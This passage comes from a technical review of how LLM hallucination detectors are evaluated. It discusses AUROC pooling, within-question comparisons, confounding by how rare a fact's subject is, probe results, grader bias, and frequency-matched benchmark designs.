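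The table gives AUROCs for Llama 3.1 8B. "Both facts known" covers the Scientist QA questions for which the model had passed both checks.

| Detector | Scientist QA, both facts known | Scientist QA, all questions | TriviaQA | Mathematical problems |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Altering the question | 0.910 | 0.794 | 0.949 | 0.747 |
| Best probe on activations for each test | 0.730 | 0.657 | 0.873 | 0.806 |
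| SelfCheckGPT | 0.593 | 0.580 | 0.747 | 0.790 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.518 | 0.528 | 0.708 | 0.503 |

The new detector did far better than the uncertainty scores on errors despite knowledge, but the comparison is uneven because it trains on labelled examples, which SelfCheckGPT and semantic entropy don't need, and takes 80 of its 127 inputs from the model's activations. Altering the question does seem to help, because the detector beat a similar one that lacked the features from altered questions. The detector also reached 0.931 on questions about athletes, musicians and buildings after training only on scientists, though these questions had the same two-name format as the training questions.

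Semantic entropy's result is harder to interpret. Its score of 0.518 where the facts are known is consistent with the idea that it detects missing knowledge. But it scored only 0.528 on the full set, where Tong and colleagues attribute 43% of the errors to missing knowledge, and a good detector of missing knowledge should have improved more.

The format may be part of the problem, because sampled answers have little room to vary when there are only two names to choose from. They may vary as much when the model is right as when it is wrong. Outside evidence made the errors easy to find. A checker that compared the answer with both scientists' full profiles had an AUROC of 0.987 on the full set.

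### Confident errors despite knowledge

A different approach keeps the question the same and changes the text around it. In *HACK*, Simhi, Gekhman and colleagues (2025) asked Llama 3.1 8B, Mistral 7B and Gemma 2 9B each trivia question six times. They counted a fact as known if all six answers were right and as unknown if all six were wrong. Few questions fell in between. They then asked the questions about known facts again after a different opening, such as an instruction to be truthful, a hesitant request for help, or a story about a student who only needs to pass a test.

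The models now got 4% to 14% of the known questions wrong. Llama had consistently named the polar bear as Greenland's national animal, but changed its answer to the Arctic fox when told to be "truthful and meticulously accurate".

To check that the two groups of errors differed, Simhi and colleagues adjusted the models' activations in a direction associated with right answers. This corrected 13% to 21% of the errors on known TriviaQA questions but only 5% to 7% of those on unknown ones. The gap supports dividing the errors this way, but the modest success on known questions also shows that an error can be hard to correct even when the model has the relevant fact.

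They then sorted the errors on known questions by certainty, using the probability of the first token, the gap between the two likeliest tokens, or semantic entropy. For each measure, they set the cutoff where it best separated right from wrong answers. Depending on the model, dataset and measure, between 9% and 43% of the errors were on the certain side. The other 57% to 91% were on the uncertain side, where a detector with that cutoff would flag them. Uncertainty can therefore signal an error even when the model has the knowledge to avoid it.

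On Natural Questions, methods that withhold an answer when the model seems uncertain performed well on errors in general but much worse on confident ones. Probes did only slightly worse on confident errors, and adding such errors to a probe's training examples improved results on them by 1 to 5 percentage points over existing methods.

The uncertainty methods' performance dropped largely because of how the errors were selected. Simhi and colleagues chose errors that scored high on certainty measures, so other certainty measures were likely to miss them too. The probes' result is more informative because it suggests that activations contain evidence of error that the output probabilities lack.

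The confident errors also recurred more often than chance would predict when Simhi and colleagues changed the opening. Among Mistral's errors on Natural Questions, those with high token probability overlapped by 41% between two sets of openings, compared with 14% for random groups of errors of the same size.

Post-training may make the problem worse. About 20% of errors had a certainty of at least 0.5 in the base version of Mistral and at least 0.9 in the instruction-tuned version.

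Agnimo and colleagues did not test what the models knew, but they separated errors by task, and two of the tasks are relevant here. In the document task described earlier, the prompt contains the needed facts. Averaged over three models, semantic entropy had an AUROC of 0.42 on this task, which is below chance, and 0.68 on short factual questions. Answer probability did better, with 0.64 on the document task and 0.71 on the short questions. For the two Llama models, however, it did not distinguish correct from incorrect responses of similar length on the document task.

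In the other task, the models should decline to answer questions about invented entities. Answer probability reached 0.67 at separating good responses from bad ones, and semantic entropy reached 0.58. The models know nothing about any of these entities, so differences in knowledge can't explain these results.

### If models learn more of the rare facts

In ordinary trivia tests, small models make only a small minority of their errors on questions they know the answer to. In Simhi and colleagues' study, Llama 3.1 8B consistently knew the answers to 66.0% of the TriviaQA questions. After the most realistic openings, it got 5.2% of those wrong, which is 3.4% of all questions. It never answered 30.6% of the questions correctly. If it still got all of those wrong after the new openings, it knew the answer in about one error in ten. The same calculation for Natural Questions gives about one in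 twenty.

Tong and colleagues' breakdown of errors on TriviaQA supports the same conclusion. They attribute 37% to missing knowledge, 48% to wrong knowledge and 11% to distraction by a competing association. These categories are rough, since the same method attributed 15% of the errors on known facts in Scientist QA to missing knowledge.

The share of errors that occur despite knowledge should rise as models learn more. GPT-5.2 at high thinking passed both checks on 87% of the Scientist QA questions. It answered 6.25% of those questions wrong, and 37.20% of the rest. If a successor had the same two error rates but passed both checks on 97% of the questions, its overall error rate would fall from 10.3% to 7.2%, while the share of its errors that occurred despite knowledge would rise from 53% to 84%. Gemini passed both checks about as often as this hypothetical successor, and its shares in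 two settings were 78% and 80%. This is weak support, because Gemini made fewer than 100 errors in each setting and had helped write the questions.

A detector that responds to ignorance would become less useful under such a shift. If its AUROC stayed at 0.85 for errors from ignorance and 0.55 for errors despite knowledge, its overall AUROC would still fall from 0.82 to 0.64 as the share of errors from ignorance fell from 90% to 30%.

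But better models may also make fewer mistakes about facts they know. With more thinking, Claude's errors after passing both checks fell from 424 to 66. Its other errors fell less steeply, so these made up a smaller share of the total. DeepSeek's fell from 600 to 140, and GPT-5.2's only from 198 to 159, while Gemini's rose from 57 to 74. Calderon and colleagues also found that reasoning recovered many facts that models had stored but could not recall directly. Errors from ignorance will continue, because people will keep asking about events and private details that no training text contains.

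These studies can't show which trend will dominate. They test models at one point in time, on questions or prompts that the researchers designed to provoke errors, so they don't measure how the mix of errors changes in everyday use. The detector scores also come from models with at most 13 billion parameters, which lack far more facts than the leading models do. If ignorance causes a smaller share of the leading models' errors, the same detectors may work less well on those models.

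## Comparing answers to the same question

A model that answers the same question ten times may be right six times and wrong four. All ten answers concern the same subject, so a detector that measures only the subject's rarity gives them all the same score. If a detector scores the right answers differently from the wrong ones, the subject's rarity cannot explain the difference, and neither can the question's topic, wording or difficulty. Most of the tests described so far use one answer per question, which makes this comparison impossible.

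### What a single AUROC combines

The right and wrong answers that AUROC compares can belong to the same question or to different questions. Bulut (2026), in *It's the Problem, Not the Path*, writes the overall score as a weighted average of these two cases:

pooled AUROC = λ × within-question AUROC + (1 − λ) × between-question AUROC

Here λ is the share of pairs whose two answers are to the same question. With one answer per question there are no such pairs, so λ is 0 and the pooled AUROC depends only on comparisons between questions. A detector could then score 0.95 without using the answers, much as the pure rarity detector scored 0.80 on the thousand invented questions.

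Zhou, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Certainty Is Not Just Correctness*, give a small example. A model answers two questions ten times each, getting nine answers right on the first question and one on the second. A detector assigns a certainty of 1 to every answer to the first question and 0 to every answer to the second. Of the 100 pairs, 81 match a right answer to the first question with a wrong answer to the second, and the detector orders all of these correctly. It gets one pair backwards, and the other 18 pairs lie within a question and are ties:

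pooled AUROC = (81 + 18 × 0.5) / 100 = 0.90

The AUROC within each question is 0.50. In this example λ is 0.18, which is high because there are only two questions. In Zhou and colleagues' real data, λ averaged less than 0.01. The pooled score will therefore hardly reflect comparisons between answers to the same question, so researchers who collect several answers per question also need to report the within-question score separately.

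Bulut shows that a predictor can score highly without any information about the answer being judged. The data were 192,315 solutions by DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, to 91,573 mathematics problems. Bulut predicted whether each solution was right using only the model's success rate on its other attempts at the same problem. For 92% of the problems, there was only one other attempt. The AUROC was 0.873, within the range of 0.79 to 0.95 that earlier studies reported for probes on reasoning models. Within a problem, however, this predictor ranks every failed attempt above every successful one. If one of two attempts succeeds, it predicts failure for the successful attempt, because the other failed, and success for the failed attempt, because the other succeeded.

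Bulut also rebuilt a published probe that predicts success from the first few tokens of a solution, using 128 mathematics problems with 256 solutions each. After four tokens, the probe had a pooled AUROC of 0.849. On the 22 problems with enough right and wrong solutions to compare within each problem, it scored 0.496, and it stayed close to chance at all ten positions tested, up to the 512th token. A probe trained on differences between solutions to the same problem did little better, averaging at most 0.556. A pooled score of 0.85 can therefore come almost entirely from information about the question. These results don't show that a finished answer lacks signs of error, since a solution has hardly begun after four tokens.

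Good calibration doesn't guarantee that a detector can compare answers to the same question either. Taubenfeld, Sheffer and colleagues (2025), in *Confidence Improves Self-Consistency in LLMs*, tested four confidence measures on nine models and four sets of reasoning problems, with 30 responses per problem. They compared right and wrong responses to the same problem. The best-calibrated measure, in which the model rates its answer as 0 or 1, gave the right response a higher score in only 52.2% of pairs. P(True) was less well calibrated but did so in 62.3%.

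### Certainty about questions and certainty about answers

Zhou and colleagues made the most detailed comparison. They tested five reasoning models on two years of AIME, a mathematics competition for school students, and on GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions. They scored every response with four measures of certainty, each averaged over the response's tokens. One was the log-probability of the likeliest token and another was the negative of the entropy. The other two, self-certainty and the logit gap, also depend on how improbable the lower-ranked tokens are:

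self-certainty = −(log p₁ + log p₂ + … + log p₂₀) / 20

logit gap = log p₁ − log p₂₀

Here p₁ is the probability of the likeliest token at a position and p₂₀ that of the twentieth likeliest.

To measure how well certainty ranked answers, they averaged the within-question AUROC over all questions with both right and wrong responses. To measure how well it ranked questions, they took pairs of questions with different success rates and counted how often the model's average certainty was higher on the question it answered correctly more often. In both cases, 0.5 is chance. The table gives results for two of the measures.

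| Model | Logit gap, ranking answers | Logit gap, ranking questions | Top token's log-probability, ranking answers | Top token's log-probability, ranking questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 0.674 | 0.764 | 0.493 | 0.640 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.647 | 0.758 | 0.501 | 0.642 |
| Gemma 4 E4B | 0.656 | 0.776 | 0.667 | 0.775 |
| Gemma 4 26B | 0.568 | 0.732 | 0.471 | 0.610 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 0.529 | 0.668 | 0.508 | 0.628 |
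| Average | 0.615 | 0.740 | 0.528 | 0.659 |

For every model, all four certainty measures ranked questions better than they ranked answers to the same question, by 0.08 to 0.16. For four of the five models, the log-probability of the most likely token was no better than chance, or barely better, at picking out the correct answers to a question. Averaged over the models, self-certainty gave almost the same results as the logit gap, and entropy almost the same as log-probability.

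The two columns for each measure are not strictly comparable, because averaging certainty over many responses removes noise and so makes questions easier to rank. Zhou and colleagues therefore also compared individual responses. With the logit gap, the right response had higher certainty than the wrong one in 58.3% of pairs from the same question and 80.1% of pairs from different questions. The pooled AUROC, the figure usually reported, was 0.799 and would have hidden the weaker same-question result.

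Some of the advantage comes from questions that a model always gets right or always gets wrong. These contribute to the ranking of questions but can't appear in a within-question test. Without them, the logit gap's average score for ranking questions fell from 0.740 to 0.666, only 0.05 above its average for ranking answers, and the confidence interval for this difference included zero. For Gemma 4 26B, the logit gap ranked answers better than questions. However, removing these questions also narrows the range of difficulty, which makes the remaining questions harder to rank.

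The results also depend on which tokens are measured. Certainty over the first 1,000 tokens ranked questions nearly as well as certainty over the whole response, but most of the information about whether a particular response was right came from tokens near the end. When Zhou and colleagues scored only the tokens of the final answer, the logit gap's average for ranking answers rose slightly, to 0.633.

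Zhou and colleagues show that uncertainty reflects a question's difficulty more than an answer's correctness. They did not measure training frequency, and rarity is only one source of difficulty. Their questions were mathematics and science problems, and an algebra problem can be hard without mentioning anything rare.

### What the question alone predicts

If a benchmark has only one answer per question, researchers can still check how much a detector adds to a predictor that sees only the question. Seo, Lee and Yeo (2025), in *Quantifying Genuine Awareness in Hallucination Prediction Beyond Question-Side Shortcuts*, applied this check to probes on Llama 3 8B. They divide the information available to a probe into a question side, such as the topic and the type of question, and a model side, such as whether the model knows the answer. They estimate the model side by subtraction:

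model-side contribution ≈ AUROC of the probe − AUROC of the question-only baseline

For the baseline, they gave each question to sBERT, a language model with only 22.7 million parameters that turns text into a list of numbers. They then trained a classifier to predict from those numbers whether Llama would answer correctly. sBERT has no access to Llama's internal state and presumably contains few of the answers, so the classifier has to rely on general features of the questions.

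Such features can be very informative. Llama answered 73% of the yes-or-no questions in Mintaka correctly but only 40% of those with numerical answers. In ParaRel, the answer key lists physics as the only field of the scientist Daniel Bernoulli, who also worked in mathematics and medicine. If the key often omits correct answers to questions about people's fields of work, a classifier can learn to expect errors on all such questions.

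On six sets of questions, the baseline's AUROC ranged from 0.667 to 0.826. Seo and colleagues then removed some of the shortcuts from four of the sets by dropping certain types of question or testing on topics absent from the training examples. The table compares the baseline with the probe before and after these changes.

| Question set | Question-only baseline | Probe | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
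| ParaRel, original | 0.826 | 0.888 | 0.062 |
| ParaRel, new topics | 0.576 | 0.703 | 0.128 |
| Mintaka, original | 0.667 | 0.771 | 0.104 |
| Mintaka, fewer question types and new topics | 0.616 | 0.728 | 0.112 |
| HotpotQA, original | 0.684 | 0.806 | 0.122 |
| HotpotQA, no two-way choices | 0.554 | 0.732 | 0.178 |
| Explain, original | 0.694 | 0.847 | 0.153 |
| Explain, new topics | 0.619 | 0.686 | 0.067 |

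(Two of these differences are uncertain. For the original Mintaka, Seo and colleagues print 0.085, which doesn't match their own scores. They also give a second baseline for the original HotpotQA, 0.701, which would reduce the difference to 0.104.)

On the original ParaRel, the baseline scored within 0.062 of the probe's 0.888. Reporting only the probe's score would have greatly exaggerated how much the probe learned from the model's internal state.

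The differences between the probe's and baseline's scores are harder to interpret as amounts of self-knowledge, because that assumes the probe's score is the sum of separate contributions from self-knowledge and question-side shortcuts. If it were, removing the shortcuts would lower both scores equally and leave the difference unchanged. On ParaRel, the baseline fell by 0.251 and the probe by 0.184, so the difference doubled. On Explain, which asks for longer explanations, the baseline fell by 0.075 and the probe by 0.161, so the difference shrank by more than half. New topics also make it harder for a probe to apply what it learned in training, which could account for the smaller difference on Explain.

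AUROCs would not be additive even under ideal conditions. Suppose the question side and the model side are independent signals, each normally distributed with the same spread for right and wrong answers, and each has an AUROC of 0.80 alone. The best combination of the two has an AUROC of 0.88. Subtracting the baseline leaves only 0.08 for the model side, although alone it would be 0.30 above chance. The difference is better read as what the probe adds to this particular baseline.

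The baseline probably also misses much of the effect of rarity. A model as small as sBERT can recognise that a question is about a film director, but may not be able to tell a famous director from an obscure one. If Llama's probe detects the director's obscurity, the subtraction counts this as self-knowledge. Adding page views or training counts to the baseline would make it a much better control for rarity. In Cheang and colleagues' test, page views alone did about as well as answer probability.

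Seo and colleagues also measured confidence, using the probabilities of the most likely first tokens of the answer. When they told Llama to answer in one word, confidence held up better than the probe on new topics. On ParaRel, its AUROC rose from 0.692 to 0.731, while the probe's fell from 0.888 to 0.703. This suggests that confidence depends less than a trained probe does on shortcuts specific to one set of questions.

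All of these methods predict an error before the model has written its answer. Seo and colleagues chose this design so that a probe could not succeed by assessing how plausible the answer sounded. Every answer to a question therefore gets the same prediction, so these methods can't show whether a detector detects that a particular claim is false.

### Probes on answers to factual questions

Sharma, Sayem and Ibrahim (2026), in *LLM Hallucination Detection via Low-rank Multilinear Decomposition*, report pooled and within-question scores for three probes that use the model's activations as it generates an answer. They collected ten answers per question from Qwen2.5 7B and Llama 3.1 8B and kept all the answers to a question together in either the training set or the test set. The table gives the AUROCs for the weakest and strongest probes on TruthfulQA, a set of questions about common misconceptions,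 and on TyDiQA-GP, where each question comes with a passage containing the answer.

| Probe and model | TruthfulQA, pooled | TruthfulQA, within question | TyDiQA-GP, pooled | TyDiQA-GP, within question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HARP, Qwen | 0.775 | 0.678 | 0.799 | 0.827 |
| HARP, Llama | 0.796 | 0.678 | 0.750 | 0.759 |
| LOTUS, Qwen | 0.878 | 0.821 | 0.879 | 0.881 |
| LOTUS, Llama | 0.892 | 0.827 | 0.825 | 0.813 |

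On TruthfulQA, differences between questions accounted for some of each probe's pooled score, particularly HARP's. When the model was given a passage, the within-question scores were about as high as the pooled ones, perhaps because the model then depends less on whether it has learned the fact. Even HARP's lowest score is well above chance, so these probes respond to something in the answers and not only to how rare the subject is.

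The probe may be detecting something other than falsehood. Sharma and colleagues used automatic similarity scores to label answers, counting an answer as right if its wording or meaning was close enough to a reference answer. A probe could gain an advantage by learning which styles of answer, such as short ones, tend to pass this check.

The comparison leaves out semantic entropy and other detectors that give one score per question, which always get 0.5 on this test. Semantic entropy could be separating questions by rarity or by whether the model knows the answer, and a within-question test can't distinguish these two explanations.

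### Right answers that the model never gives

Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025), in *Inside-Out*, compared right and wrong answers to about 1,700 factual questions. The questions asked who someone is married to, who wrote a book, which company makes a product and which record label represents an artist. Gekhman and colleagues chose these relations because each question has one clear answer that is hard to guess. They sampled 1,000 answers per question from Llama 3 8B, Mistral 7B and Gemma 2 9B, and had another model mark each answer against the answer key. For each question they calculated

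K = (pairs in which the right answer scores higher) / (all pairs of one right and one wrong answer)

This is a within-question AUROC that gives no credit for ties.

Within-question tests normally drop a question if the model gives the same false answer every time, because there is no right answer to compare it with. This would exclude many common misconceptions. For 56% of the questions Gekhman and colleagues used, all 1,000 sampled answers were wrong. They kept these questions by adding the right answer from the answer key, so their test includes errors that the model makes consistently.

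They scored each answer by its probability, by P(True), and with a linear probe on the activations produced when the model reads the question and answer together. For all three models and all four relations, the probe had a higher average K than any probability-based score. Its relative advantage over the best of those scores averaged 40%, ranging from 14% for Llama to 57% for Gemma. P(True) was always the best probability-based score, so the models were better at judging a given answer than at assigning the right one a high probability.

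One question was which company makes the Volvo B58. This is a bus made by Volvo Buses, but BMW also makes an engine called the B58. The table shows how the scores for Gemma ranked six possible answers.

| Answer | Correct? | Probability | P(True) | Probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Volvo Buses | yes | about 0 | 0.980 | 0.465 |
| Volvo | yes | 0.012 | 0.926 | 0.080 |
| BMW | no | 0.761 | 0.941 | 0.024 |
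| BMW Group | no | 0.001 | 0.980 | 0.065 |
| BMW engines | no | about 0 | 0.245 | 0.028 |
| Stellantis | no | about 0 | about 0 | 0.002 |
| K | | 0.375 | 0.625 | 1 |

A detector based on probability would pass "BMW" and flag "Volvo", although both answers concern the same bus. The probe ranks both right answers above all the wrong ones. But it scores "Volvo" at only 0.080, so a detector that flagged everything below 0.5 would reject it along with the errors. A user who sees a single answer needs a cutoff that works for all questions, which a perfect ranking within one question doesn't provide.

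In 9% of questions, the probe ranked the right answer above every wrong one even though the model never produced it in 1,000 attempts. This is strong evidence that the probe uses information the model's output probabilities lack. The gain in accuracy was smaller. The models' default answers were right 21.2% of the time. Choosing the most probable of the sampled answers raised this to 22.3%, and choosing the one the probe ranked highest raised it to 23.7%. A perfect detector would have reached 44.3%, because the samples for many questions included a right answer that the probe did not rank first.

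A probe trained on one answer per question could learn to detect whether the subject is familiar to the model, since most right answers come from questions on familiar subjects and most wrong ones from questions on unfamiliar subjects. Gekhman and colleagues avoided this by choosing 2,000 questions that the model answered correctly by default and pairing each right answer with a wrong answer to the same question. To get the wrong answers, they sampled from the model at a setting that makes unlikely words more common.

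This stops the subject's rarity from separating right answers from wrong ones in the probe's training data, but the answers still differ in other ways. The right answers were the model's default choices and matched the answer key exactly, while the wrong ones were often answers it would rarely give. The probe could therefore have learned to score likely answers, or names in their standard form, higher. Favoring likely answers can't explain the probe's success with answers the model never gave, but favoring standard names might, because those answers were added from the key.

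### When the wrong answer is a more common name

Comparing answers to the same question holds the subject's rarity constant, but some answers are still more common than others. "BMW" surely appears far more often in training text than "Volvo Buses". A detector that accepted common names and flagged rare ones would make the same mistake on this pair as answer probability did. It would succeed whenever the right answer is the more common name, without any information about truth. If the right answer were the more common name in 70% of pairs, this detector would have a within-question AUROC of 0.70.

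In Ni and colleagues' data on films, songs and basketball players, the wrong answers were often more popular than the right ones. By a rough estimate that ignores ties, a detector that favoured popular names would rank the right answer above the wrong one in only 21% to 56% of the open models' pairs. A preference for popular names would therefore not easily explain a high within-question score on questions like these.

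A more serious alternative is that detectors track how strongly the subject and answer are associated. The same wrong answers tended to appear alongside the subject less often than the right ones, so a detector that measured only co-occurrence would order 53% to 95% of the pairs correctly, again ignoring ties. It would fail on questions like the one about the bus if "B58" appears more often with BMW than with Volvo.

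Gekhman and colleagues did not count how often the answers occur in training text, either alone or with the subject. Their results rule out the subject's rarity as the reason the probe prefers right answers, but they don't show how much of its success comes from the association between subject and answer. A stricter test would use right and wrong answers that are equally common as names and appear equally often with the subject. Few questions have such answers, because people write facts about a subject more often than any particular falsehood, so researchers may have to match claims across different questions.

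## Benchmarks that hold frequency fixed

Methods that medical statisticians use to compare unlike cases can also match claims from different questions. *Accommodating covariates in receiver operating characteristic analysis* (Janes, Longton and Pepe, 2009) describes a hypothetical diagnostic test that is equally accurate at two study centres, although healthy people get higher readings at one of them. If that centre also has a larger share of ill people, pooling the results makes the test look more accurate than it is at either centre, and rarity can inflate a detector's score in the same way.

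### Balancing the thousand questions

In the earlier example of 1,000 invented questions, the model gave 400 wrong and 100 right answers about rare subjects, and the reverse about common ones, so a detector that flagged every rare question scored 0.80. To remove this advantage, a researcher can keep 100 answers from each of the four combinations and discard the other 600. The remaining 400 answers make 40,000 pairs of one wrong and one right answer. The detector orders 10,000 of these correctly and 10,000 backwards, and the rest are ties:

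AUROC = (10,000 + 20,000 × 0.5) / 40,000 = 0.50

Balancing the sample does not remove the effect of rarity on the AUROC of a detector that responds to both rarity and error. The better detector in that example also ranked every rare question above every common one, but ordered 70% of the pairs within each group correctly. Its AUROC was 0.864 on the full set. On the balanced set it is (10,000 + 20,000 × 0.7) / 40,000, or 0.60. The full set overstates the within-group figure of 0.70, and the balanced set understates it because half of its pairs still compare a rare subject with a common one. Janes and colleagues' example shows the same two distortions. Janes and Pepe (2008), in *Matching in studies of classification accuracy*, conclude that researchers who match their samples must still adjust the analysis.

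Stratifying solves this by comparing only answers in the same frequency group:

adjusted AUROC = Σ (share of wrong answers in group g) × (AUROC in group g)

Frequency-matched AUROC is the chance that a random wrong answer gets a higher error score than a random right answer about a similarly common subject. The better detector scores 0.70 on both sets, so there is no need to discard 600 answers to calculate it. In the full set, though, 80% of the wrong answers concern rare subjects, so the average mostly reflects that group. Separate figures for each group would reveal whether a detector works on rare subjects but fails on common ones.

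Matching is a finer version that pairs each wrong answer with a right answer of nearly the same count. But frequency can't predict errors in a matched set, so researchers can't use it to measure how much a detector adds to what frequency already predicts. To measure that as well, they need to keep the original sample.

Regression treats frequency as a continuous quantity instead of dividing it into groups. Following Janes and colleagues, a researcher would fit a line to the right answers only,

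expected score = a + b × log(frequency)

then subtract the expected score from every answer's actual score and calculate the AUROC from what remains. Fitting the line to all the answers would be easier, since it needs no labels, but it can make a good detector look worse. Rare subjects have more wrong answers, so even a detector unaffected by rarity gives them higher scores on average. Subtracting that average removes real evidence of error. In the thousand questions, a detector unaffected by rarity would drop from 0.80 to 0.70 if its scores followed bell curves of equal width for right and wrong answers.

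### How much data this takes

Correct answers about rare subjects can be hard to collect. In Cheang and colleagues' least popular group, LLaMA answered only 5% of questions correctly, so collecting 100 correct answers would take about 2,000 questions. It got 48% of the most popular group wrong, so collecting 100 wrong answers from that group would take only about 210. A stronger model would answer more of the rare questions correctly, and wrong answers about popular subjects would probably then be harder to collect.

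AUROC estimates from small groups of answers are imprecise. *Does the Ranking Hold?* (2026) tested two small models on 200 trivia questions each, and they answered 12 and 5 correctly. The 95% confidence intervals for the detectors' AUROCs were 0.13 to 0.36 wide, and the study could not establish which detector was best for either model. With 100 right and 100 wrong answers, an AUROC of 0.70 has a 95% interval of roughly 0.63 to 0.77. That interval rules out chance performance but is too wide to separate two similar detectors.

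Frequency also varies within each group. Suppose half of the 500 rare questions are about very rare subjects, with 10% accuracy, and the other half are about moderately rare ones, with 30% accuracy. Accuracy over the whole group is still 20%. A detector that distinguishes only these two levels of rarity would have an AUROC of 0.66 within the group. Narrower groups reduce this problem but contain fewer answers, and AUROC can't be computed for a group with no right answers.

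### Reversing a fact

Another approach swaps the two entities in a statement. *Supposedly Equivalent Facts That Aren't?* (He, He and colleagues, 2025) uses relations that hold in both directions. If Diego Maradona has a sibling named Raul Maradona, then Raul has a sibling named Diego. The two statements are equally true and contain the same names, so reversal holds fixed both how often each name appears and how often they appear together. Grouping facts by the subject's frequency does not control for this co-occurrence.

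He and colleagues took facts about spouses, siblings, twinned towns and shared borders from a subset of Wikidata, a public database. They estimated each entity's frequency by counting its names in Dolma, an open training corpus associated with the OLMo models, and classed an entity as common if its names occurred at least 100,000 times. They then asked instruction-tuned models whether each fact was true, in both directions, with up to 36 combinations of alternative names. One "yes" among these counted as recognising the fact.

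The table gives the percentage of facts that OLMo 2 32B recognised when asked a question. In the first two pairs of columns, Wikidata lists the common entity first.

| Relation | Rarer name under 1,000 times, common name first | Same facts, rare name first | Rarer name 10,000–100,000 times, common name first | Same facts, rarer name first | Both names common, original order | Same facts, reversed |
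|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spouse | 70.9 | 45.0 | 75.2 | 66.2 | 66.6 | 67.3 |
| Sibling | 78.6 | 67.5 | 84.3 | 83.6 | 78.0 | 77.9 |
| Twinned town | 17.6 | 11.0 | 23.8 | 18.0 | 23.1 | 23.2 |
| Shared border | 14.7 | 14.1 | 50.7 | 48.5 | 67.4 | 67.6 |

The model recognised more facts when the common name came first, and the gap mostly shrank as the other name became more frequent. When both names were common, no difference was statistically significant. Putting the common name first also helped on facts that Wikidata lists with the rare entity first. Facts about borders were an exception, as the gap for the rarest names was not significant in OLMo 2 32B and was reversed in Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B.

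He and colleagues suggest that writers tend to make the famous entity the subject of a sentence, so that order appears more often in the training corpus. They did not count how often each order appears. Both versions contain the same names, so name frequency alone can't explain the gap, and the position of the rare name also matters.

The study did not test detectors, and all its statements were true, so a model that agreed with everything would have scored perfectly. A tendency to agree may explain why Llama 3.1 8B accepted 89% of the statements about twinned towns in the rarest group, compared with 18% for the much larger OLMo model.

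A test of detectors would also need false statements with the same frequencies. Suppose a famous town A is twinned with an obscure town B, and a famous town C with an obscure town D. Swapping the twins gives two false statements, A with D and C with B, provided those towns are not also twinned. Writing all four statements in both orders gives eight. Each name then appears equally often in true and false statements, and equally often in first place in each, so neither the frequency of the names nor their order could predict which statements are false. True pairs would probably still appear together more often in the training data, so a detector could succeed by tracking that association. Siblings would suit this design poorly, because shared surnames would identify many true pairs.

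All of these methods depend on good frequency counts. He et al. compared the log of each entity's count in Dolma with the log of its count in Wikidata and found a Pearson correlation of 0.291 and a rank correlation of 0.255. If the relationship is linear, matching entities perfectly on Wikidata counts would still leave about 92% of the variance in log Dolma counts (1 − 0.291²).

The corpus counts are noisy too, which may partly explain the weak correlation. He and colleagues added up the matches for all of an entity's names, and Gottesman and colleagues found that including nicknames can bring in many irrelevant passages. The result also doesn't apply directly to Wikipedia page views, which measure readers' interest rather than the number of database entries.

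### Response length and biased labels

Answer length can inflate a detector's measured accuracy. Longer answers have a lower total probability, so a detector based on that probability rates them as more uncertain. Automatic graders that compare an answer's wording with a short reference also tend to mark long answers wrong, even when they are right. The detector then scores higher because it predicts the grader's mistakes.

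Santilli, Goliński and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Uncertainty Quantification Evaluation in Language Models*, tested eight uncertainty scores with seven graders, on four question sets and four models. Changing only the grader changed which detectors came out best. Answer length alone was competitive with the real detectors under graders based on wording or text similarity, but it came last when another language model judged the answers. The language-model judges agreed best with human labels on 450 answers, each labelled by four people.

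Grading mistakes that are unrelated to the detector do less harm. Let A be the true AUROC, r the share of answers graded right that really are right, and w the share graded wrong that really are wrong. Then

measured AUROC = A × r × w + 0.5 × [(1 − r)w + r(1 − w)] + (1 − A)(1 − r)(1 − w)

If r and w are both 0.9, a true score of 0.80 becomes 0.74 and a true score of 0.75 becomes 0.70. Both scores move towards 0.5, but the better detector still scores higher. If the mistakes correlate with the uncertainty score, the order can change.

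Santilli and colleagues mention rare words as another possible source of correlated mistakes but did not test it. An unusual word could raise the model's uncertainty and reduce the overlap with the reference answer, so the grader would mark a correct answer wrong. Rarity would then seem to predict errors the model didn't make. Holding frequency fixed doesn't correct these labels, so researchers should check the grader against human judgement, particularly on rare truths.

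Averaging over tokens doesn't reliably remove the effect of length. *UNCERTAINTY-LINE* (Vashurin, Goloburda and colleagues, 2025) measured how uncertainty scores from Llama 3.1 8B changed with output length in translation, summarisation and mathematics. In the examples the paper highlights, uncertainty rose with length when measured by whole-answer probability, but fell when measured by perplexity or average token entropy.

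Comparing answers of similar length is a useful check, but they can still differ in difficulty. *U-Space* (2026) therefore also runs a controlled experiment, lengthening the model's reasoning while keeping the question and answer the same. Changing a fact's training frequency is harder because it requires further training. Controlling for length and frequency together also takes more data. With three length groups and three frequency groups, a benchmark would need 1,800 answers to have 100 right and 100 wrong in every combination.

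### Whether to adjust for rarity at all

Holding frequency fixed may remove something a detector should respond to. If a model answers wrongly because a fact was too rare for it to learn, rarity is one of the causes of the error. The memorising model in Kalai and colleagues' proof is the extreme case. At each training frequency, its answers are nearly all right or nearly all wrong, so a frequency-adjusted AUROC has hardly any pairs of right and wrong answers to compare, even though uncertainty detects the errors almost perfectly.

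Vashurin and colleagues faced a similar choice about length. In translation, length had little relation to quality, so they subtracted its whole effect from the uncertainty score. In mathematics, longer solutions were more often wrong, so they subtracted the trend in uncertainty with length but added back the trend in quality. This makes sense if the aim is a useful warning. Applied to rarity, however, adding back the trend would return the pure rarity detector to an AUROC of 0.80, and a detector that gave every answer the same uncertainty score would also reach 0.80.

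The case for adjusting for frequency is that the adjusted score can distinguish a detector that responds to missing knowledge from one that responds only to rare subjects, which a pooled score can't do. A detector that identifies which particular facts the model has learned can work within the rare group, because the model has learned some of those facts and not others. Adjustment lowers the score of a detector that relies only on the subject's rarity. It can also underrate a detector that does respond to missing knowledge, but mainly when the model has learned all equally rare facts to a similar degree, which leaves little variation in knowledge to detect.

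A benchmark could go further and also adjust for what the model knows. In medical research, *Not always towards the null* lists adjusting for a mediator, an intermediate step between a cause and its effect, among the adjustments that can increase bias. Missing knowledge is the intermediate step between rarity and error, though the comparison is loose because a detector's AUROC does not estimate a causal effect. A test restricted to facts the model knows can show whether a detector finds other kinds of error, but it would be a poor measure of how well the detector works in normal use.

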